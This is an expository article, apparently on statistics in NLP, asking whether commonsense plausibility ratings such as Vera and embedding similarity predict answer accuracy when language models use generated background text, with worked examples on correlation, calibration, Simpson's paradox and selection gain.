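# Do commonsense ratings and embedding similarity predict answer accuracy in model-generated text?

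## Generated text as an aid to answering questions

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It can answer a question directly, or it can first write something about the question, such as a background fact, an explanation or a short story in which the situation occurs, which may improve the answer. Much of the research on this idea uses commonsense questions, which concern everyday matters that people rarely write down.

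Some generated text helps a model answer questions, some makes no difference, and some turns a right answer into a wrong one. The direct way to measure the effect is to have a model answer questions with known answers, with and without the text. Where that test is impossible or too expensive, researchers instead use a proxy score that a program computes from the text. Two such scores are commonsense ratings, which estimate how well a statement agrees with everyday knowledge, and embedding similarity, which measures how close the text is to the question after an encoder turns both into vectors. Whether either score predicts correct answers depends partly on what the text is for and how researchers measure its effect.

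### Generated knowledge prompting

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe a simple version of the procedure in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*. One language model writes text that another uses to answer questions, and neither needs extra training for this.

The writing model receives a one-line instruction, five demonstrations written by people, and the new question. Each demonstration pairs a question with a statement that makes it easier without giving the answer away. For the fill-in-the-blank sentence "penguins have … wings", the statement is that birds have two wings and a penguin is a bird. Under Liu and colleagues' guideline, "penguins have two wings" would be a poor demonstration because it leaves nothing to reason about. In their experiments, GPT-3 generated 20 statements per question on most datasets, and the researchers discarded empty or repeated ones.

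The answering model next reads the question once on its own and once with each statement placed in front of it. Each time it assigns a probability to every answer option. Write q₀ for the bare question and qₘ for the question preceded by statement number m. The final answer is the option a with the highest probability in any of these readings:

answer = the a that maximises max over m = 0, …, M of p(a | qₘ)

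The answer therefore depends on a single statement. Liu and colleagues also tried adding or multiplying the probabilities across all statements. On a set of school science questions, both methods scored about two points lower than using only the most decisive statement.

An invented example shows what can happen. Someone fills a glass bottle to the brim with water, seals it and leaves it in a freezer overnight. What happens to the bottle? The options are that it cracks, stays as it was, turns soft or fills with air. Suppose the answering model gives these probabilities:

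| Text before the question | Cracks (correct) | Stays as it was | Turns soft | Fills with air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| "Water expands when it turns to ice." | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| "Glass is made mainly from sand." | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| "Water takes up less space when it turns to ice." | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

Without a generated statement, the model picks the wrong option. Adding the true statement about ice leads it to the correct one, adding the true statement about glass changes almost nothing, and adding the false statement increases its confidence in the wrong option. The highest confidence in the table, 0.86, is for the correct option, so the procedure returns that answer. If the false statement had raised confidence in "stays as it was" to 0.90, the procedure would have returned the wrong answer, because it selects for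 confidence and doesn't separately check for truth.

The example also shows how proxy scores can go wrong. A perfect truth detector would give the fact about sand the same score as the fact about expanding ice. A measure of topical closeness would probably give similar scores to the two statements about ice, which contradict each other but share most of their words.

### Accuracy, gain and chance

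Answer accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly when given the generated text or after training on such text. Accuracy gain is that figure minus the accuracy without the text, and it can be negative. Both need to be compared with the chance level, the score expected from blind guessing, which is 50% with two options, 20% with five and 12.5% with eight. An accuracy of 45% is well above chance on an eight-option test but below chance on a two-option one.

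These are Liu and colleagues' main results in those terms, as percentages. "Fine-tuned" means the answering model had already been trained on questions of the same kind.

| Dataset | Options | Chance | Answering model | Without text | With text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumerSense (number facts) | 12 | 8.3 | Not fine-tuned | 64.1 | 72.5 | +8.4 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday situations) | 5 | 20 | Not fine-tuned | 39.9 | 47.3 | +7.4 |
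| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 20 | Fine-tuned | 85.2 | 85.3 | +0.2 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 (true or false) | 2 | 50 | Fine-tuned | 70.2 | 73.0 | +2.8 |
| QASC (school science) | 8 | 12.5 | Not fine-tuned | 44.9 | 55.0 | +10.1 |
| QASC | 8 | 12.5 | Fine-tuned | 76.7 | 80.3 | +3.6 |

The gains shrink when the answering model is already good at the task. As a control, the researchers put random sentences before the CommonsenseQA questions, and the accuracy of the model without fine-tuning fell from 39.9% to 21.8%, barely above guessing. The fine-tuned model scored 85.4% with the same kind of random sentences, slightly more than with statements written for the question. A text's usefulness therefore depends on the answering model as well as the text, so a score computed from the text alone can capture only part of it.

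Another control used sentences that GPT-3 wrote by continuing the question, without being asked for helpful knowledge. Being on topic evidently helped, since these sentences produced about three quarters of the gain from the purpose-written statements on the QASC development questions and closer to one third on CommonsenseQA.

The factual accuracy of the generated text also matters. Two specialists labelled up to 50 statements from each of two datasets, all of which had changed the model's answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. They judged 83% of the statements factually correct. They considered 93% of the statements that corrected the answer helpful. Of those that made the answer wrong, they considered 39% harmful and 21% helpful. Of the statements that they considered harmful and that made the answer wrong, 86% were false. This is decent evidence that false statements do harm.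 However, the sample left out every text that had no effect on the answer, so it provides little evidence about statements like the one on glass and sand.

Ranking generated texts by answer accuracy can give the opposite order from ranking them by accuracy gain. Bian, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Rule or Story, Which is a Better Commonsense Expression*, had three models write stories and general rules about questions from 28 commonsense datasets, then answer the questions with that material in view. On QASC, ChatGPT scored 75.7% without a story and 77.4% with its own stories, a gain of 1.7 points. The much smaller Vicuna went from 27.1% to 40.5% with its own stories, a larger gain of 13.4 points despite its lower accuracy. Stories could also reduce accuracy. On one part of HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a described scene continues, they lowered ChatGPT's score from 67.6% to 61.0%.

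### Context or training data

In all of these experiments, the model reads the text as context while answering a question, and the text has no effect after that question. Generated text can also be used to train a student model, whose later accuracy then shows how useful the text was. Bian and colleagues also fine-tuned Vicuna on a filtered selection of its own stories, and the tuned model then wrote new stories to help it answer new questions.

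A text can be good as context for answering a question but poor as training data, or the reverse. The fact that water expands when it freezes settles the bottle question for any model that reads it, but a student model that already has this fact gains nothing from training on it again. A false statement in context can ruin the one answer it accompanies. In a training set of thousands, the same statement may have little effect, but if similar errors recur, they may teach the student a mistake that appears throughout its answers. Evidence that a score picks out good context is therefore only indirect evidence that it picks out good training data.

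Using generated texts as context also lets researchers test each text on its own question. A training run gives accuracy figures for the whole set, which don't isolate the contribution of any single text.

### Why researchers use proxies, and two kinds of them

Cost is now a weaker reason not to test generated context directly. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports sending 346,009 requests from 37 datasets to a commercial model for under ten US dollars, so anyone with answer labels can afford such a test.

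Generated texts often have to be selected without labels. A system answering a user's new question has no answer key, so it must decide which of its 20 statements to rely on before anyone can tell it whether its answer is right. Labelling by hand is difficult at scale. Bian and colleagues had 14,000 stories and 14,000 rules from each of two models for one comparison, and described labelling all their generated text by hand as impractical. Testing every possible selection of training data is also infeasible, because there are more than 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 texts out of 1,000 and each choice would need its own training run. A score that ranks the texts beforehand makes selection manageable, provided that higher-ranked texts lead to more accurate answers.

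Proxy scores differ in whether computing them requires the correct answer. The wrong-to-right filter in the study by Bian and colleagues does require it, because the filter keeps a story only if the model answered wrongly without the story and correctly with it. This is close to a direct test on a single question, but it is noisy, since a text that merely disrupts the model's prediction may pass by luck when there are only two options. The same study used a less strict measure based on perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to the model. The researchers computed the perplexity of the story, question and correct answer as one sequence, then recomputed it with the story's words shuffled. If perplexity is much lower with the story intact, the whole sequence, including the correct answer, is more predictable to the model when the story is in order.

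Other scores can be computed without an answer key. One comes from Vera, a model that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained in *VERA* to rate the plausibility of commonsense statements from 0 to 1. Another is the cosine similarity between a text and its question. A third is the answering model's own confidence, which generated knowledge prompting uses to choose among statements.

Scores that use the correct answer are closely tied to accuracy, but they require labeled questions and can reward a text for simply stating the answer. Other scores work on any text, including text about questions nobody has answered yet, but researchers must establish separately whether these scores relate to accuracy. Bian and colleagues combined the two kinds by first applying the wrong-to-right filter, then ranking the remaining stories by commonsense rating plus similarity.

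### Where the benchmarks stand now

Many of the experiments on these scores date from 2021 to 2024 and used models that are weak by current standards. The table compares the percentage of questions answered correctly without generated text in Bian and colleagues' study and in Deußer and colleagues' 2026 study. Gemma-4-E4B is a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B is a mid-sized open model, and Jev is a commercial model that chooses among options and writes no text. The two studies worded their questions differently, so small differences between their results mean little.

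| Benchmark | Chance | Vicuna 7B | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Gemma-4-E4B | Qwen3.8-27B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (two parts in the older study) | 25 | 45.8 and 28.9 | 67.6 and 73.6 | 82.9 | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| WinoGrande (what an ambiguous reference points to) | 50 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 61.6 | 76.3 | 91.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 35.6 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 85.6 | 88.2 |
| αNLI (which event explains an outcome) | 50 | 59.6 | 76.2 | 77.8 | 84.9 | 83.9 |
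| ARC (school science; easy and hard parts in the older study) | about 25 | 59.3 and 42.6 | 92.5 and 82.3 | 93.2 | 98.0 | 98.8 |

Humans score above 95% on HellaSwag, according to *Chain-based Distillation for Effective Initialization of Variable-Sized Small Language Models* (2026), so the best of these models is at about human level there. Generated text could add at most 4.5 points to its score, whereas Vicuna had room to gain more than 50. Part of the rise in scores may be due to old public test questions ending up in training data, and Deußer and colleagues advise caution about long-established English benchmarks for that reason.

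Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score near its ceiling and their scores differ by no more than measurement error. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. Strong models still make mistakes on easy material, mostly because they are inconsistent. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, report that the top five models solved 96% to 98% of elementary tasks on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed on every repeat and every close variant.

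Small models have more room to improve than the leading systems. *Think Twice* (2026) lists small open base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, at roughly 40% to 47% on OpenBookQA, a four-option science test. Such models are natural candidates for the student role, and older findings about generated text probably apply better to them than to the leading systems. Small models may also be good enough to write the text. In the 2021 experiments, only large versions of GPT-3 produced statements that helped noticeably, but in *Rainier*, Liu, Hallinan and colleagues (2022) trained a far smaller generator whose statements surpassed GPT-3's in quality.

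Accuracy on these benchmarks only partly predicts wider ability. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran 23 open models on WinoGrande, HellaSwag and two other commonsense tests, and tested whether the scores predicted performance on eight further tasks that require similar reasoning. The scores were consistently good predictors for two of the tasks, one about characters' false beliefs and one about physical plausibility, but predicted performance on the other six inconsistently or not at all.

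## What it means for a score to track accuracy

Researchers can check a proxy score on questions whose answers they already know. They score a set of texts, record how each text affected the model's answers, and compare the scores with the effects. They can compare them in several ways, and a score can do well on one and badly on another.

### Correlation, ranking and calibration

The usual summary is Pearson's correlation coefficient, written r. For texts with scores s₁, s₂, … and outcomes y₁, y₂, …, with averages s̄ and ȳ,

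r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points lie to a sloping straight line. Its square is the share of the variation in outcomes that the line accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3 leaves 91% of the variation unexplained.

Rank correlations use only the order of the texts. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's formula applied to ranks. Kendall's τ (tau) is the number of text pairs in the same order by score and by outcome, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.5 means the two orders agree on 75% of pairs. Rank measures limit the influence of any one extreme text, but they treat small and large differences alike.

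For a single text the outcome is often just right or wrong. The natural measure then is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen text that led to a correct answer outscores a randomly chosen text that led to an incorrect one:

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

AUROC is 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for perfect separation. If half the texts lead to correct answers, and scores in the correct and incorrect groups follow bell curves of the same width, a correlation of 0.25 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64 and a correlation of 0.5 to about 0.79.

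A score is calibrated if its values match the rate of correct answers, so that 80% of texts scored 0.8 lead to correct answers. To measure miscalibration, researchers sort the texts into bins by score and average the gap between each bin's mean score and its accuracy, weighting each bin by the number of texts in it.

In an invented example, three of six texts led to correct answers. One score gives those three 0.93, 0.92 and 0.91, and gives the others 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88. Its AUROC is a perfect 1 and its Pearson correlation is 0.88, but it is badly calibrated because it averages about 0.9 when accuracy is only 50%. Another score gives all six texts 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among them. Calibration matters when keeping every text above a fixed threshold of reliability, but keeping the best tenth requires only the correct order.

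Recalibrating a score therefore doesn't necessarily help with selecting better answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested this on language models that judge other models' answers. Adjusting the judges' scores with an order-preserving function raised their correlation with reference scores by about 23% on average, but barely changed the quality of the answers they selected.

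### Texts, datasets and generators

All of these measures can be computed at different levels. At the item level, each point is one text and its outcome, which is either whether the answer was right or how much the text changed the probability of the correct option. In the frozen bottle example, the true statement about ice raised that probability by 0.48, the statement about sand lowered it by 0.01, and the false statement lowered it by 0.31. At the dataset level, each point is the average score and average accuracy over one dataset. At the generator level, each point is an average over everything one text-producing model wrote.

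Agreement at each level is useful for a different decision. Choosing which of 20 statements to put before a question requires item-level agreement, while generator-level agreement is needed to choose which model should write the statements. Dataset-level agreement helps predict which benchmarks will go well, but people filtering texts don't choose between benchmarks. The correlations Bian and colleagues report, 0.612 for commonsense ratings and 0.226 for embedding similarity, are dataset-level figures.

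Researchers who evaluate translations and summaries have faced the same choice for years, using human ratings instead of answer accuracy. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared four ways of grouping the points, each with three correlation coefficients, on 32 automatic metrics. On a standard set of summaries, no two of the twelve combinations ranked the metrics identically, and changing the grouping affected the rankings more than changing the coefficient. Pooling all the points and using Pearson's r gave the most repeatable rankings. They excluded another grouping, which averages over all systems for each input and then correlates across inputs, because it may only reflect how difficult the inputs are. A dataset-level correlation has much the same structure.

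Agreement is often higher for averages than for single items. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviews this pattern and notes that BLEU and ROUGE, the long-dominant word-overlap metrics for translation and summarisation, were first validated only on whole systems. Averaging cancels independent errors but does not remove systematic bias. If a judge agrees with the truth on 60% of single comparisons between two systems, and its errors are independent, the majority of 100 such comparisons favours the better system about 98% of the time.

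Both effects appear in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026). Five judge models each compared 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems, and a person had already voted on each pair. Every judge agreed poorly with the human votes on single comparisons. The median Cohen's κ (kappa), which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.22, and the highest was 0.30. But when the judges' verdicts were used to rank the nine systems, two judges had a τ of 0.89 with the human ranking, two had 0.67, and one had 0.17. The two best judges needed 25 verdicts to recover the human preference reliably on 22 of the 23 system pairs with a clear gap, often fewer than were needed with the human votes themselves. The worst judge failed on 16 of the 23 at every sample size tested, which is what a bias would produce.

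So a low item-level figure doesn't settle whether a score can rank generators usefully. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) likewise found that a judge's results on single instances don't always predict how well it ranks systems. Rankings of a few systems are also crude evidence. With nine systems, the difference between a τ of 0.89 and one of 0.67 comes down to the order of four of the 36 pairs, and Han and Kim found every judge's τ compatible with purely random errors.

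### When the trend across datasets reverses within them

More seriously, a correlation across groups can have the opposite sign from the correlation inside every group, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. In the invented example below, a researcher divides each dataset's texts into thirds by score. The average score is 0.1 below the dataset's average in the lowest third and 0.1 above it in the highest third. The remaining figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

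| Dataset | Average score | Without text | Lowest-scored third | Middle third | Highest-scored third | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.6 | 35 | 42 | 40 | 38 | +5 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 57 | 62 | 60 | 58 | +3 |
| Easy | 0.8 | 79 | 82 | 80 | 78 | +1 |

Average score and average accuracy with text (40, 60 and 80) have a correlation of 1.0 across the three datasets, but within each dataset the correlation is −1.0. Pooling all nine cells gives 0.63, which looks like decent support for the score, even though keeping only the top-scored third lowers accuracy by two points in every dataset.

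A short identity shows how the pieces combine. Let B_s and B_y be the shares of the variance in score and outcome that lie between groups. Then

r(pooled) = √(B_s · B_y) · r(between) + √((1 − B_s)(1 − B_y)) · r(within)

Here 99% of the variance in accuracy lies between datasets, so what happens inside them hardly affects the pooled figure.

Real data can be nearly as lopsided. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5 scored four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a pooled correlation of 0.47 with the reference quality scores, but only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. By the identity, distinguishing answers to the same prompt contributed about 0.06 of the 0.47. The rest came from agreement between the two sets of scores on which prompts tended to get good answers.

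A metric can correlate with translation quality without using the translation at all. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) compared 26 metrics on English-to-German translations, including one deliberately given only the source sentence. That metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so its correlation with human ratings within sentences is exactly 0. Pooled over all sentences, its correlation was 0.262, which put it 13th, ahead of BLEU at 0.149. It detects difficulty, which correlates with the ratings because hard sentences get worse translations. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) tested a metric of this kind, Sentinel-src-24, and found it to be the best existing estimator of translation difficulty.

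The same could happen with generated stories. If questions about familiar situations are easier to answer and also lead to more plausible stories, then plausibility will correlate with accuracy even if the model ignores the stories. A simple control is to compute a score from the question alone. If that score predicts accuracy as well as the story's score does, the correlation is not evidence that better stories lead to better answers.

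### Why gain is the better outcome

Accuracy gain removes much of this confounding by subtracting the model's accuracy without the text. It also removes differences in chance level between datasets. In the table above, switching from accuracy to gain changes the correlation across datasets from 1.0 to −1.0. DiIanni and Deutsch similarly recommend correlating the differences between translations of the same sentence instead of their raw scores. Under that measure, the blind metric falls to zero.

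Accuracy gains tend to be small where accuracy is already high. If proxy scores are also high there, that alone can produce a negative correlation between score and gain. Dividing the gain by the room left for improvement, or comparing only datasets with similar starting accuracy, reduces this problem.

Gain is also noisier than accuracy. On 500 questions, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such accuracies, measured on separate sets of questions, is about 3.1 points. Asking the same questions with and without the text reduces it to about 1.4 points if only a tenth of the answers change between right and wrong. Many real gains are no larger than that, so a weak correlation with gain may reflect noisy measurement as much as a poor score.

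### Narrow ranges, outliers and repeated points

A correlation also depends on how varied the texts are. Suppose score and outcome have a straight-line relation with correlation R over a wide range of texts, and a researcher then looks at a subset in which the spread of the scores has shrunk to a fraction u of its former size. With the same scatter around the line, the correlation in the subset is

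r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²)

Halving the spread of scores reduces a correlation of 0.5 to about 0.28, even though the underlying relation hasn't changed. A test on texts that have already passed a filter will therefore understate how well the score tracks accuracy on unfiltered text.

Conversely, a correlation can overstate how well a score tracks accuracy. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers to the candidates, the judge's pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82. But the judge was no better at comparing answers of similar quality, where it still ranked 67.6% of the pairs it didn't tie correctly. Choosing among texts from one competent generator mostly involves comparisons between answers of similar quality.

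When a correlation is computed from few points, one or two of them can decide the result. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reports that a translation metric called YiSi-2 correlated at 0.92 with human ratings of 22 English-to-German systems, but at −0.01 without two outlying systems. For German-to-English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four. Even 28 datasets give an imprecise estimate, since a correlation of 0.3 over 28 independent points has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.61.

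Researchers can get more points by plotting each dataset several times, for instance once for each of three models with each of two kinds of text. That turns 28 points into 168 and does remarkable things to the p-value, the probability of seeing a correlation at least this strong if there were no relation. The standard test computes

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

and looks up the result. For a correlation of 0.3, 28 points give a p-value of about 0.12, and 168 points give one below 0.0001. But the test assumes that every point is independent, whereas six points from one dataset share its questions and its difficulty. A rough correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)·ρ_s·ρ_y, where m is the number of points per dataset and the two ρ terms measure, from 0 to 1, how alike the scores and the outcomes of one dataset are. If both are 0.9, the 168 points are worth about 33, and the p-value is back to roughly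 0.09. Another solution is to resample whole groups when estimating uncertainty, as Landesberg did with prompts, so that related points enter or leave together.

A pooled coefficient can also combine results that vary widely in size, even when they all have the same sign. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, had 2,976 people rate how similar pairs of model answers were. The best automatic similarity measure correlated with these ratings at 0.75 overall, but the correlation ranged from 0.51 to 0.91 depending on the model that wrote the answers and the dataset that supplied the prompts. On a new dataset, the correlation would probably fall within that range but could fall outside it.

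### From correlation to selection gain

The practical question is how much better the outcome becomes if a researcher keeps only the top-scored texts instead of the same number chosen at random. A simple model gives a prediction. Express the score S and the usefulness Y of each text in standard deviations from their averages, and assume that together they follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-dimensional bell curve, with item-level correlation r. Then

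Y = r·S + √(1 − r²)·E

where E is noise unrelated to the score, with an average of zero. Among texts that score above a cut-off t the noise still averages zero, so their average usefulness is r times their average score. For a normal distribution that average score is φ(t)/p, where φ(t) is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off and p is the share of texts kept. This gives

selection gain = r · φ(t) / p

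For the top 10%, the cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The curve's height there is 0.1755, which divided by 0.10 gives 1.755. The expected gain, in standard deviations of usefulness, is 1.755 times the item-level correlation. The multiplier is 0.80 for keeping the top half, 1.27 for the top quarter and 2.67 for the top 1%, so stricter selection helps, but each additional text discarded per text kept adds less.

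If usefulness has a standard deviation of ten percentage points across texts and its item-level correlation with the score is 0.2, keeping the top-scoring tenth of texts should raise average usefulness by about 3.5 points. Mistakenly using a dataset-level correlation of 0.6 would give an estimate of 10.5 points.

The model makes a further prediction that Landesberg's data can test. When a judge picks the best of several candidates for one prompt, its choice should achieve a share r of the improvement that a perfect judge would achieve over random choice, with r measured within prompts. These are the results for five judges on about 500 prompts:

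| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The within-prompt correlation predicts every result to within six percentage points, while the pooled correlation overestimates the results by 11 to 23 points. The formula predicts well for such a crude model, though five judges are a small sample.

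The formula for the gain from selection fails when the correlation comes mostly from one end of the scale. For example, a score might give the worst tenth of texts a low mark and all the others the same higher mark. Its item-level correlation could be 0.5, for which the formula predicts a gain of 0.88 standard deviations from keeping the top tenth. The actual gain would be 0.17, because the score can only exclude the worst texts. The formula also assumes a single round of selection and texts whose effects don't depend on each other. Training on a filtered set, or selecting repeatedly on the same score, can break both assumptions.

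A simulation in *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) supports a similar conclusion. The paper used verifiers, programs that score each step of a model's written reasoning, to choose among 40 chains of reasoning per question. The verifiers agreed only weakly with human judgements of the steps, yet the chosen chains were right 12.6 percentage points more often than random ones, averaged over nine datasets. To check whether such weak agreement could plausibly produce that improvement, the researchers generated artificial verifier and human scores with a chosen correlation between them. They counted a chain as correct if more than 75% of its steps were correct according to the simulated human scores.

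| Verifier correlation | None used | 0.075 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

A correlation of 0.25 raises accuracy by 12 points, from 0.19 to 0.31. The improvement grows faster than the normal formula predicts, from about four points per 0.1 of correlation when the correlation is weak to nearly eight when it is strong. This is expected when correctness is a threshold that few chains reach, because a small improvement in average quality lifts few of them over it. The size of the effect also depends on the number of candidates. A perfect verifier fails only if no candidate is correct, so an accuracy of 0.98 starting from 0.19 implies roughly 19 independent chains per choice. With two or three candidates, the same correlations would raise accuracy much less.

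The simulation also favors the verifier because its simulated human scores determine by definition whether a chain is correct, whereas the truth of a background statement only partly determines whether it helps. If a rating correlates at 0.5 with truth, truth correlates at 0.3 with usefulness, and the rating has no other connection to usefulness, then the rating correlates with usefulness at only 0.15. In the simulation, a correlation of 0.15 gives an accuracy of 0.26, compared with 0.48 for a correlation of 0.5.

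A weak score is worth even less as a supplement to direct tests. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) combines a few human ratings with many automatic scores to estimate which of two translation systems is better. The share of human ratings this saves is roughly the square of the correlation, across sentences, between the two systems' difference in automatic score and their difference in human rating. A correlation of 0.3 saves about 9% of the ratings, as does one of −0.3, because the method can correct for the sign. Selecting the top tenth by score, by contrast, gives an expected gain of 0.53 standard deviations when the correlation is 0.3 and an equally large loss when it is −0.3.

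## Commonsense ratings

Commonsense ratings score how plausible something is. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example that using a fork is more plausible than eating one. Early programs estimated plausibility from how often words occur together, and their estimates agreed moderately with human ratings for common word pairs. Bian and colleagues instead rated their stories with Vera, a model trained on millions of statements labelled true or false.

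### How Vera produces a rating

Labelled falsehoods about everyday life are rare in ordinary text, so Liu and colleagues, who built Vera, made them from quiz questions. They combined each question with each of its answer options to form a statement, which they labelled true if the option was correct and false otherwise. The frozen bottle question would give one true statement, that the bottle cracks, and three false ones. They made about 400,000 statements from nineteen question-answering datasets. For nine of the datasets, they also had a small language model propose 50 answers per question and turned the three least probable into extra false statements.

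Two knowledge bases (large collections of everyday facts) supplied about 6.3 million more statements. Nearly all their entries are true, so the researchers created false ones by swapping in random subjects. This method is noisy because a swap can produce a true statement that is labeled false, as when "cats" replaces "dogs" in "dogs have fur".

Vera is a fine-tuned version of the encoder from T5, a general language model, and has about 5 billion parameters. It turns a statement into a vector h, and a final layer reduces the vector to a single number z, called the logit. The rating s is

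s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a rating of 0.5, which serves as the boundary between statements predicted true and false.

Training adjusts the model to reduce a weighted sum of three penalties, or losses:

L = L_bin + L_mc + 0.1 · L_ctr

The binary loss treats each statement separately. With y = 1 for a true statement and y = 0 for a false one,

L_bin = −y log s − (1 − y) log(1 − s)

The multi-class loss compares the statements made from one question. If z* is the logit of the true statement and the sum covers every statement in the group,

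L_mc = −log( exp(z*) / Σ exp(z_c) )

This loss trains Vera to score the true statement higher than false ones that share most of its words. In effect, it also trains Vera to answer multiple-choice questions, which affects how to interpret its results as a filter.

The contrastive loss works on the vectors. For a given statement, let P be the other statements in the training batch with the same label and N those with the opposite label. Then

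L_ctr = −log( Σ_P exp(cos(h, h_k)/τ) / Σ_(P and N) exp(cos(h, h_k)/τ) )

where τ is a constant set to 0.05. Minimising it draws true statements together and separates them from false ones. Liu and colleagues found that it helped mostly on datasets absent from the training data.

They trained Vera first on the knowledge bases and then on the question-answering data, because the knowledge bases are larger but noisier. This worked better than using either source alone or mixing the two.

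The ratings were overconfident, so the researchers applied temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant T before computing the rating. If T were 2, a logit of 4 would give a rating of 0.88 instead of 0.98. They chose the T that minimised calibration error on held-out questions. Scaling does not change the order of the ratings or which ones exceed 0.5, so a filter with a cut-off of 0.5 keeps the same statements.

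Vera can answer a multiple-choice question by rating the statement for each option and choosing the one with the highest rating. Its accuracy averaged 85.5% on held-out questions from datasets it was trained on, and 81.7% and 83.4% on two groups of datasets it was not trained on. Flan-T5, the best competing model overall, was four to six points behind on each group, so Vera's ability extends to unfamiliar datasets.

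### Scope and weaknesses

Vera is meant for single declarative statements that make sense without context and are true or false according to widely shared everyday knowledge. It is not meant for encyclopedic facts (such as the capital of Slovenia), fictional worlds, or long texts with many parts, but it still returns a rating for them. The median statement length in the question-answering datasets used for training ranged from 10 to 39 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas the ChatGPT stories in the study by Bian and colleagues averaged 83 words, even without counting words like "the".

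Liu and colleagues also warn that Vera is not very robust to paraphrase and negation. They tested it on 27 commonsense errors reported by ChatGPT users, along with a corrected version of each. Vera rated "70 is a smaller number than 58" at 0.14 and the version with "larger" at 0.85. It rated the claim that a cube has eight faces at 0.46 and the claim that it has six at 0.70. That order is correct, but the false claim was only 0.04 below the 0.5 cut-off.

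Vera did worse on eclipses. It gave 0.86 to the claim that a lunar eclipse can follow a solar eclipse the next day, and 0.48 to the claim that this is impossible. The second claim is correct, because a solar eclipse needs a new moon and a lunar eclipse needs a full moon, which comes about two weeks later. The ratings of two opposite claims should add up to 1, as they nearly do for the claims about 70 and 58, but these add up to 1.34. Overall, Vera caught 74% of the errors with a precision of 91%, which works out to 20 of the 27 errors and two false alarms.

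### Filtering generated knowledge

In generated knowledge prompting, one persuasive false statement can lead to a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues tested whether they could prevent this by dropping every statement that Vera rated 0.5 or lower. The answering model, UnifiedQA-large, averaged 60.45% accuracy on ten datasets without added text. Adding statements from GPT-3 raised this to 67.44%, and filtering them raised it to 70.67%. With statements from Rainier, the smaller generator, accuracy was 61.78% before filtering and 64.88% after.

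The table breaks down the GPT-3 results and adds Vera's accuracy when it answers the questions itself. All figures except the question counts are percentages or percentage points.

| Dataset | Questions | No text | GPT-3 statements | Filtered statements | Gain from filter | Vera alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 70.2 | 74.6 | 77.6 | +3.0 | 83.2 |
| ARC, easy | 570 | 69.1 | 75.4 | 80.0 | +4.6 | 88.1 |
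| ARC, hard | 299 | 55.9 | 64.6 | 67.6 | +3.0 | 78.6 |
| AI2 Science, elementary | 123 | 69.1 | 69.9 | 78.1 | +8.1 | 93.5 |
| AI2 Science, middle school | 125 | 64.8 | 72.8 | 78.4 | +5.6 | 86.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 61.4 | 70.2 | 71.9 | +1.7 | 78.0 |
| QASC | 926 | 43.1 | 63.8 | 66.2 | +2.4 | 73.3 |
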